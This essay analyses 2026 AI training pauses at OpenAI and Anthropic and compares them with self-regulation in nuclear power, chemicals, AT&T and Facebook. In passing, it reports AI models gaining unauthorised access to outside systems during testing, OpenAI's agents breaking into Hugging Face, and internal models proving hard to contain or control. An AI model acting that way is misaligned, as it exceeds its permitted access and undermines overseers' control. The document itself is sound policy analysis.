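A rule in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, best explains the restrictions on Astra. The original 2023 version allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or lower after accounting for safeguards. The 2025 version requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

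OpenAI applied the rule within a day of deciding that it "cannot rule out" this level of ability. No outside campaign could have demanded the restrictions, because the test results were internal. The company could also have called the evidence too unclear to act on, as Anthropic had done in February. Here a voluntary promise does seem to have constrained a lab. California's SB 53 may have given the promise some legal force, though it is uncertain whether the law covers this document.

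But OpenAI's leadership had the final say. Within four weeks it decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and by then the company had begun rewriting the framework.

Criticism is the hardest of the three to assess. By mid-August OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety or alignment. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is plausible, since such specialists are hard to replace. But the article gives no reasons for the four departures, so it is unclear whether anyone left in protest.

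A comparison with Anthropic also suggests that general criticism was not enough to make a company pause training. Every major lab had reported incidents, and Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. But on 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said in a report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Its incident had been less dramatic than OpenAI's, and it no longer had a rule that called for pausing.

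The break-in and the rule are probably enough to explain what OpenAI stopped. Criticism may have had more influence on how much the company disclosed and how it presented the measures. Forlini noticed that OpenAI described itself as "pacing model development", which echoed the July letter.

### From Amodei's essays to a delayed model

Anthropic asked for collective restraint for months before it slowed its own training. In June it published a blog post that Axios described as calling for a global pause in AI development (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

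He proposed that labs give independent evaluators almost the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay.

Some of Anthropic's staff wanted more. A few days before the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), the head of the company's alignment work replied that Coxon was right.

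On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

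Six days later Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company needed the time to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. It had also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models' capabilities to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable.

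Amodei wrote that neither a security or safety incident nor any credible concern about one had caused the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also called stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because he thinks it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

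### Why six weeks may buy only three days

Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thought this estimate was slightly too low.

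The six-week delay applies to one stage of one model's training, while the forecasters were estimating when AI in general becomes dangerous. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the postponed run may start from a better design. The company can also use the computers for other work.

The 14-day wait could matter more, even though it sounds more modest, because it would apply repeatedly. If each model helps build the next, the wait delays every round of development. The forecasters estimated how much waiting periods would delay two milestones.

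| Length of wait | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. They also depend on a lab keeping the rule throughout the period of fastest progress. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, so the actual effect could be much smaller.

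The delay also comes as Anthropic's progress is accelerating. The evaluator METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Even if the delay stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks, which it does not, the company would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in 92 weeks at the old speed.

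Whether such a short delay is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risks "very small" while continuing to build. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would need an international agreement alongside it. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement. If Lifland is right, the delay is a move in the right direction but much too short. Six weeks spent on security could still prevent a serious accident if Amodei is right, even if it hardly changes when dangerous abilities arrive.

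### Restraint or positioning

Critics suspected commercial motives from the start. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the man asking everyone to slow down ran the leading company, which was preparing to sell shares. Trent thought the word "frontier" protected Anthropic from competitors. A slowdown that applies equally to every lab would help the leading lab keep its lead.

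OpenAI also had something to gain. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw selling defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises it to companies that want protection from hackers.

The stock-market listing explains Anthropic's September essay better than its November delay, because investors had already bought the shares by the time Amodei announced the delay. The company still had a share price to protect, though. The shares had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and on the day itself they rose 15.9% to $106.45. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not expect a six-week delay to do the company serious harm. If they were right, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic will give up something valuable for safety.

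The delay could also be an attempt to influence regulation. It runs until about the time a new Congress sits, and Amodei announced it together with an outline for a federal law. But the law he proposed is strict, and a company that only wanted to avoid burdensome rules would be unlikely to propose it. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei wants compulsory testing, evaluators inside every frontier lab, and freedom for states to go further in most areas. He would also let the government block the training of unacceptably dangerous models and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed on state powers and liability, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

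The pause may also have changed little inside the company. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would bring out a whistleblower. Neither had inside knowledge. The evaluators Anthropic has let in could answer the question if the company allows them to publish their findings.

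### Applying the five tests

The timing of Anthropic's delay fits pressure from its own staff better than pressure from the press. The company had planned to begin pretraining in November, so it had probably decided on the delay before Axios published its report on the 24th. But employees must have had their fears before a reporter heard about them, and Coxon had resigned more than two months earlier.

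Amodei's stated reason is somewhat more credible because it is mildly embarrassing. He admitted that the next generation of models would need a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. In August the company had said that its safeguards were good enough for its most capable models. It changed its mind in between, but Amodei did not say that critics were the cause.

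Both companies made real sacrifices. OpenAI held back its largest training run and committed to paying for ongoing monitoring, and Anthropic moved scarce researchers away from the work that keeps it competitive. But both companies controlled how much they gave up, because they chose how long to wait and which work to exempt.

Comparison with rivals is difficult because the labs also influence one another. OpenAI's pause came first, so it may have made it easier for Anthropic to slow down. Amodei believes such influence can be good. He writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, the approval of a few sought-after engineers can spread a safety measure without any petition. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever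 they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts staff.

The evidence is weakest on whether the pauses will last. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after telling the public it was on hold. Freedman told Axios that how long such efforts last depends on market pressures and on how hard alignment is to verify. Amodei said Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. A second delay, with a rival's new model already on sale, would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the first.

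## How nuclear power, chemicals, telephones and social media responded

The training pauses of 2026 are too recent to show whether a company's restraint outlasts the alarm that produced it, but older industries have a longer record. American nuclear operators, chemical makers, the telephone company AT&T and Facebook each went through a crisis in which outsiders questioned their right to carry on as before, and each gave something up.

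| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | AT&T | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What damaged legitimacy | Partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, 1979 | Gas leak at Bhopal, 1984 | Buying up rivals and refusing to connect the rest | Misuse of personal data, 2018; hate speech, 2020 |
| Who could withhold what | Regulator: permission to operate; insurers: cover | Legislators: freedom from new rules; insurers: cover | Government: the right to stay whole and private | Users: attention; advertisers: money |
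| Main concession | Inspection and grading by peers | A code of conduct | Three promises about rivals | Privacy controls; bans on some content |
| Who enforced it | Fellow executives, an insurer and the regulator | Almost nobody at first | The Justice Department, loosely | A federal regulator for privacy; nobody for content |
| How long it lasted | Since 1979 | Since 1989, with outside checks added later | Limit on takeovers loosened from 1914, gone by 1921 | Privacy order set for 20 years; some content rules loosened in 2025 |

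All four crises are famous, so they reveal little about the ordinary complaints that companies ignore.

### Nuclear plants that grade one another

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities with nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

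US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident partly to protect themselves from the consequences of each other's accidents. Investors had marked down the shares of electric utilities generally, not only those of the plant's owner. INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", according to Joseph Rees's history of the industry's reforms, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

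After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how the system works.

1. About 20 inspectors visit each site every two years. Roughly a third are permanent staff, a third are on long loan from the industry, and a third come from other utilities for that one inspection.
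2. The inspection takes five to six weeks, including two at the plant. The team also watches control-room crews handle simulated emergencies.
3. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1 and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.
4. Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot.

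The public never sees the grades, but the industry's mutual insurer does, and it charges lower premiums to sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its insurance. American law also requires every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant. Reddy, who writes about insurance for AI, notes that this gives each operator a stake in the others' safety. In the model of concessions, a bad grade makes part of the harm certain, because the premium goes up whether or not an accident happens.

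The AI Safety Index publishes its grades, but they seem to have had little effect. INPO's secret grades probably have more effect because the people who see them can act on them.

INPO is also backed by a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where workers were asleep during their shifts. INPO sent letters and scheduled more visits. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

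INPO complained about Peach Bottom for more than two years before the NRC closed the plant. The nuclear industry came to see the case as proof of INPO's power, but it is better evidence of the power INPO and the NRC have together. INPO has had some success without an NRC order. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

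### What the nuclear industry gained

In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level.

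The NRC had also tightened its rules, so these gains were not all due to INPO. Utilities had a commercial reason to improve as well. According to an INPO executive interviewed in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Safer plants therefore tend to be more profitable, which made this concession unusually easy to keep.

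The system missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten deep into the reactor's steel lid. INPO concluded that a poor safety culture had contributed, and told every other plant to check its own. The blogger Jack Devanney, by contrast, calls INPO bloated and obsessed with paperwork, and objects that it never weighs the cost of preventing an accident against the harm that other sources of energy do.

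The reforms kept existing plants running, but they didn't win the industry permission to grow. The NRC didn't approve construction of any new reactors between the accident and 2012, although high building costs and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged utilities from building them.

Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, but newcomers are less willing to join. Camacho reports that by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was "too early" to commit. Oklo, a startup that Sam Altman has backed, said it hoped to join that year. Meanwhile, the NRC planned to inspect plants less often, which its chairman justified by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. The NRC is thus reducing the oversight that made self-policing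 effective while companies with no experience of Three Mile Island are entering the industry.

### A chemical code without penalties

On 3 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of their own chemical industry, already low at 30% in 1980, fell to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

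Canadian chemical makers responded in 1985 with a code of conduct called Responsible Care. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as preventing pollution and talking to neighbours. Jennifer Nash, who studies such codes, found that trade associations had written them only in industries that people distrusted or thought unsafe.

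The code specified what companies should manage but set no pollution targets. Each member chose its own and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistent violations, but by the end of the 1990s it had never done so.

### Did members pollute less?

Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code changed what its members did. They used the toxic emissions reports that federal law had required from factories since 1987 to follow 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, until 1996.

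They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is. The government demanded emergency action after a spill of one pound of arsenic, for example, but only after 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant on the difference:

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

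If similar plants typically emit 100 units and one emits 130, it is dirtier than expected. Comparing a plant with similar ones keeps a firm from looking bad merely because it is large or makes something whose production always pollutes.

Firms that joined were dirtier than comparable firms that did not, and they improved more slowly after joining. When King and Lenox used a method that removes fixed differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. The study provides no evidence that membership helped, and only weak evidence that it made firms worse. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier compared with non-members.

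The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, progress sped up only among firms outside the programme. One possible reason is that campaigners and officials turned their attention to those firms. The reporting law may also have helped by letting anyone see what a plant released, but King and Lenox did not test that.

They attribute the code's failure to opportunism. A firm could join, benefit from the programme's good reputation and do little, because outsiders could not tell. The association's peer pressure was evidently too weak to prevent this further case of decoupling.

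### Did the industry's reputation recover?

The code may have improved the companies' reputation more than their conduct. Michael Barnett and Andrew King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) starts from the idea that firms in an industry share a reputation. One careless firm can damage it for all of them, because outsiders find it hard to tell the firms apart.

One study examined 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. For each of 735 firms with chemical operations, it compared the share return over the five days after an accident with the return expected without it. If a share was expected to rise by 1% and instead fell by 0.1%, the loss was 1.1%.

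| Period | Typical loss to other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Bhopal to the end of 1989 | About 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000, under Responsible Care | Negligible |

For a company worth $10 billion, the loss from another company's accident rose from about $30 million to $110 million, then fell almost to zero. Bhopal is not among the 92 accidents, so these are the effects of much smaller ones. Barnett and King checked whether investors had simply forgotten Bhopal over time and found no good evidence that they had. But they studied one industry before and after one reform, and other things also changed in those years.

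When a chemical company had an accident, other firms lost less if that company belonged to Responsible Care, whether or not they were members themselves. A firm could therefore benefit without joining. Barnett and King think the programme worked by providing information. Members gave plant tours, met local officials and helped one another respond quickly to accidents, so a new one came as less of a shock.

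The two studies weaken the case that lost approval will force companies to behave better. The industry seems to have repaired its standing with investors even though its members cut pollution no faster than other firms. Responsible Care had some substance, because opening a plant to its neighbours is a real change, and a firm can prepare better for accidents without polluting less. But the code relieved outside pressure well before it had an effective way to check members' conduct. The association began requiring outside certification only in the 2000s.

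The binding rules came from Congress, which in 1990 ordered plants to list their hazardous chemicals, work out what a catastrophic accident would look like and write a plan to prevent one. Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out that Responsible Care, the companies' own code, has much in common with that law. The code probably made the law easier for the companies to accept, but it did not prevent the law from passing.

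### AT&T's bargain with the government

AT&T lost its legitimacy by growing. After its telephone patents ran out in the 1890s, thousands of independent companies entered the business, and AT&T's share of American telephones fell from 95% in 1894 to 49% in 1907. Theodore Vail, who became president that year, began buying the independents. AT&T refused to connect the remaining ones to its network, so some businesses needed two telephones to reach everybody in town.

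In 1913 the Justice Department sued AT&T under the antitrust laws, and the postmaster general wanted the government to take over long-distance service. On 19 December Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, sent the attorney general a letter making three promises, later known as the Kingsbury Commitment. President Woodrow Wilson wrote the same day that it was "very gratifying" that the company had volunteered to adjust to competition.

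Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* explains why the promises cost AT&T less than they seemed to.

| Promise | Why it cost little |
|---|---|
| Sell its stake in Western Union, the main telegraph company | Western Union had never been a successful rival in long-distance telephone calls |
| Stop buying competing telephone companies if the federal regulator objected | The government allowed an exception in 1914, and from 1917 AT&T could buy a system if it sold as many lines elsewhere |
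| Connect independents to its long-distance lines | Only for exchanges more than 50 miles apart, for an extra ten cents a call, and entirely over AT&T's wires |

AT&T sold its Western Union stock, which the Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?* values at $30 million. The sale was a loss to Vail, who had been president of both companies, but it did not affect AT&T's telephone business. The limit on takeovers mattered more. Under the 1917 rule, AT&T and the independents traded territory until many towns had only one company. In 1921 Congress replaced the limit with a requirement for regulators' approval, and they granted 271 of 274 requests. By 1939 AT&T had 83% of the country's telephones and 98% of the long-distance wire.

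On the letter's hundredth anniversary, Ajit Pai, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, called it "a wolf in sheep's clothing". In his remarks at TechFreedom's forum (2013), he argued that it had protected competitors rather than competition, and warned regulators to be suspicious of companies that offer commitments. Pai often criticised telecoms regulation, and he gave little weight to what customers gained. After the swaps, people in a divided town could finally call all their neighbours. The independents had also welcomed the letter, as "a gift from Santa Claus Bell", and many of them survived.

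AT&T didn't get everything it wanted. The government ran the telephone system anyway for a year from August 1918, and in the 1930s Congress accepted the monopoly only in return for controlling its prices. But the bargain lasted for decades. When the Justice Department sued to break up the company in 1974, AT&T's lawyers traced the history of regulation back to Kingsbury's letter and argued that a 1956 settlement had already approved the company's structure, according to History of Computer Communications. The judge rejected this, and AT&T broke up in 1984, just over 70 years after it promised to leave room for competitors.

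### Facebook's two crises

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's campaign, held personal data from tens of millions of Facebook users. The data came from a personality quiz app that about 300,000 people had installed. Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect information about users' friends, which brought the total to as many as 87 million people.

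After the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018, many people posted that they were deleting their Facebook accounts. Yet Facebook's monthly users rose from 2.13 billion at the end of 2017 to 2.32 billion a year later, and its annual revenue rose by 37% to $55.8 billion. The company restricted apps further after the scandal, but it had already closed the main loophole in 2015, so the scandal can't have caused that fix.

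Regulators had more effect than users. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. The fine was by far the largest privacy penalty until then and equal to 9% of Facebook's revenue the previous year. A new 20-year order required an independent privacy committee on the board and made Mark Zuckerberg personally certify that the company was complying. Two of the five commissioners voted against the order because it let Facebook keep collecting data and using it to sell advertisements.

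Civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook in July 2020 over its handling of hate speech. More than 1,000 of Facebook's more than nine million advertisers joined publicly (Hsu and Lutz, 2020, *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?*). The 100 biggest spenders cut their spending by 12% to $221.4 million over the first 29 days of the month. The drop of about $30 million was roughly half a percent of Facebook's advertising revenue in an average 29 days that quarter.

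Most of Facebook's income comes from small businesses, as Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020) explained, and many of them felt they couldn't afford to stop advertising during the pandemic. Revenue for the quarter rose by 22%, compared with the roughly 10% Facebook had expected. The boycott may still have reduced Facebook's revenue. The pandemic had pushed many businesses into selling online, and Adweek thought this offset any damage from the boycott.

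Zuckerberg reportedly told staff that the boycotting advertisers would be back "soon enough". In an August 2020 survey of 135 American ad buyers, 46% had paused or cancelled advertisements on social media, but only 4% had cancelled altogether, according to eMarketer's report on the boycott (2020).

Facebook nevertheless changed some of its rules in the following months. Fortune (2020) reported that it banned Holocaust denial, pictures of people in blackface and certain stereotypes about Jews. The boycott can't have forced these changes through lost revenue. It may have forced them through publicity, but Holocaust survivors were running their own campaign that summer, and Facebook gave up very little by making the changes. In January 2025 the company, by then called Meta, loosened its rules on hate speech and ended its American fact-checking programme. It kept the 2020 bans, which were its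 narrowest concessions, perhaps because hardly anyone with power wanted them reversed.

### Where the comparisons with AI hold

The campaign against Facebook is the closest match for the ChatGPT boycott. Both drew a lot of attention, affected a tiny share of the company's income and were followed by a narrow change to the rules. But people stay on Facebook because their friends are there, whereas a ChatGPT user can switch to a rival and lose little. A frontier lab may also depend more heavily on a few large business customers than Facebook does on any advertiser. Consumers and business customers could therefore hurt one AI company more than they ever hurt Facebook, though most of the money it lost would go to another AI company.

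The Kingsbury Commitment suggests that an AI company's offers can be judged by whether they affect the source of its power. AT&T sold the telegraph company but kept the long-distance network. Similarly, a lab that pays for its own electricity supply or publishes more reports gives something up but keeps control over what it trains and when. Critics who thought Dario Amodei's pacing proposals would protect Anthropic's lead made much the same argument as Pai.

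Conditions in the two industries differ a good deal, however. AT&T faced a lawsuit and a serious threat of nationalisation, while American AI labs have faced nothing so severe. AT&T's network also became more valuable with every subscriber, and no foreign rival could serve its customers. Several AI companies compete, and a person can use two chatbots even if they do not connect to each other.

Responsible Care most resembles what AI companies have now, voluntary commitments with few penalties. If the comparison holds, the labs that join such schemes won't necessarily be the careful ones, and the schemes may calm the public before they change anything. But researchers could discover this about chemical firms only because the law required every plant to report its emissions, and no equivalent record exists for AI labs. Even the share-price test would be difficult, since OpenAI is private, Anthropic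 has been listed for only a few weeks, and Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from other things.

It is also unclear how far AI companies share one reputation. Americans rank Anthropic well above OpenAI, which suggests that some people distinguish between AI companies more than the public did between chemical makers. But residents voting on a data centre may not care whose it is. Barnett and King cite research on risk which found that a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can alarm people more than a deadly one with a familiar technology, because they see the small one as a sign of worse to come. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, every major lab had to explain its own incidents.

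### Could AI have its own INPO?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear power for lessons on governing AI, on subjects that include the early governance of a new technology and international security. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines industry safety bodies in nuclear power and aviation, and concludes that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function in AI too, by drawing on expertise and resources that the companies already have.

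The idea is worth taking seriously. There are few enough frontier labs for their chief executives to fit in one room, as the heads of the 26 nuclear utilities did. Engineers from rival labs would understand one another's work better than most officials could. They might also admit more to each other in private than they would publish, particularly now that California has used OpenAI's own reports against it in court.

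But the labs lack most of what gave INPO its force.

- No American agency licenses the training of AI models, so nobody could close a lab as the NRC closed Peach Bottom. The European Union can restrict sales in its own market, but a lab could keep training and selling elsewhere.
- Labs don't need insurance to train a model, so a bad grade wouldn't raise their costs automatically.
- When INPO began, utilities mostly had local monopolies and lost nothing by sharing what they knew. They continued to share after some of them had to compete, which is encouraging, but a lab's safety methods may reveal how it builds its models.
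- A safer reactor runs for more days a year and earns more. A lab that delays a model may simply lose customers.
- Nuclear engineers broadly agreed on what a well-run plant looks like. Anthropic gave up its pause rule partly because it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the danger line.

King and Lenox drew a similar contrast with the chemical industry. They thought INPO had succeeded because it had the backing of a regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Without a regulator, self-policing can fail badly. *Changing Business as Usual* cites a 2004 scheme in which American officials let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The chairman of the agency in charge abolished it during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed".

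Lawfare has published a proposal for AI, based on finance, in which an industry body would write binding rules for its members and the government could approve or change them. Part of the necessary organization already exists, since every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to a common industry group. Government supervision would also help with antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another. RAND describes models for AI security ranging from standards that the government enforces to a consortium that certifies its own members. The chemical industry's experience suggests that such a consortium would need independent inspectors and real penalties from the start.

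None of these American schemes would bind a lab in China. Nuclear operators partly solved the same problem, because an accident anywhere could harm them all. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, they set up a world association that sends inspectors across borders, and its teams still visit American plants. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan justified their fears by helping to end nuclear power in Germany and stalling its revival in the United States. But a reactor in Russia or China would not take customers from a utility in Pennsylvania, so the operators could help each other without losing business. AI companies sell to the same customers around the world, and their governments see them as competitors in a race for military and economic power.
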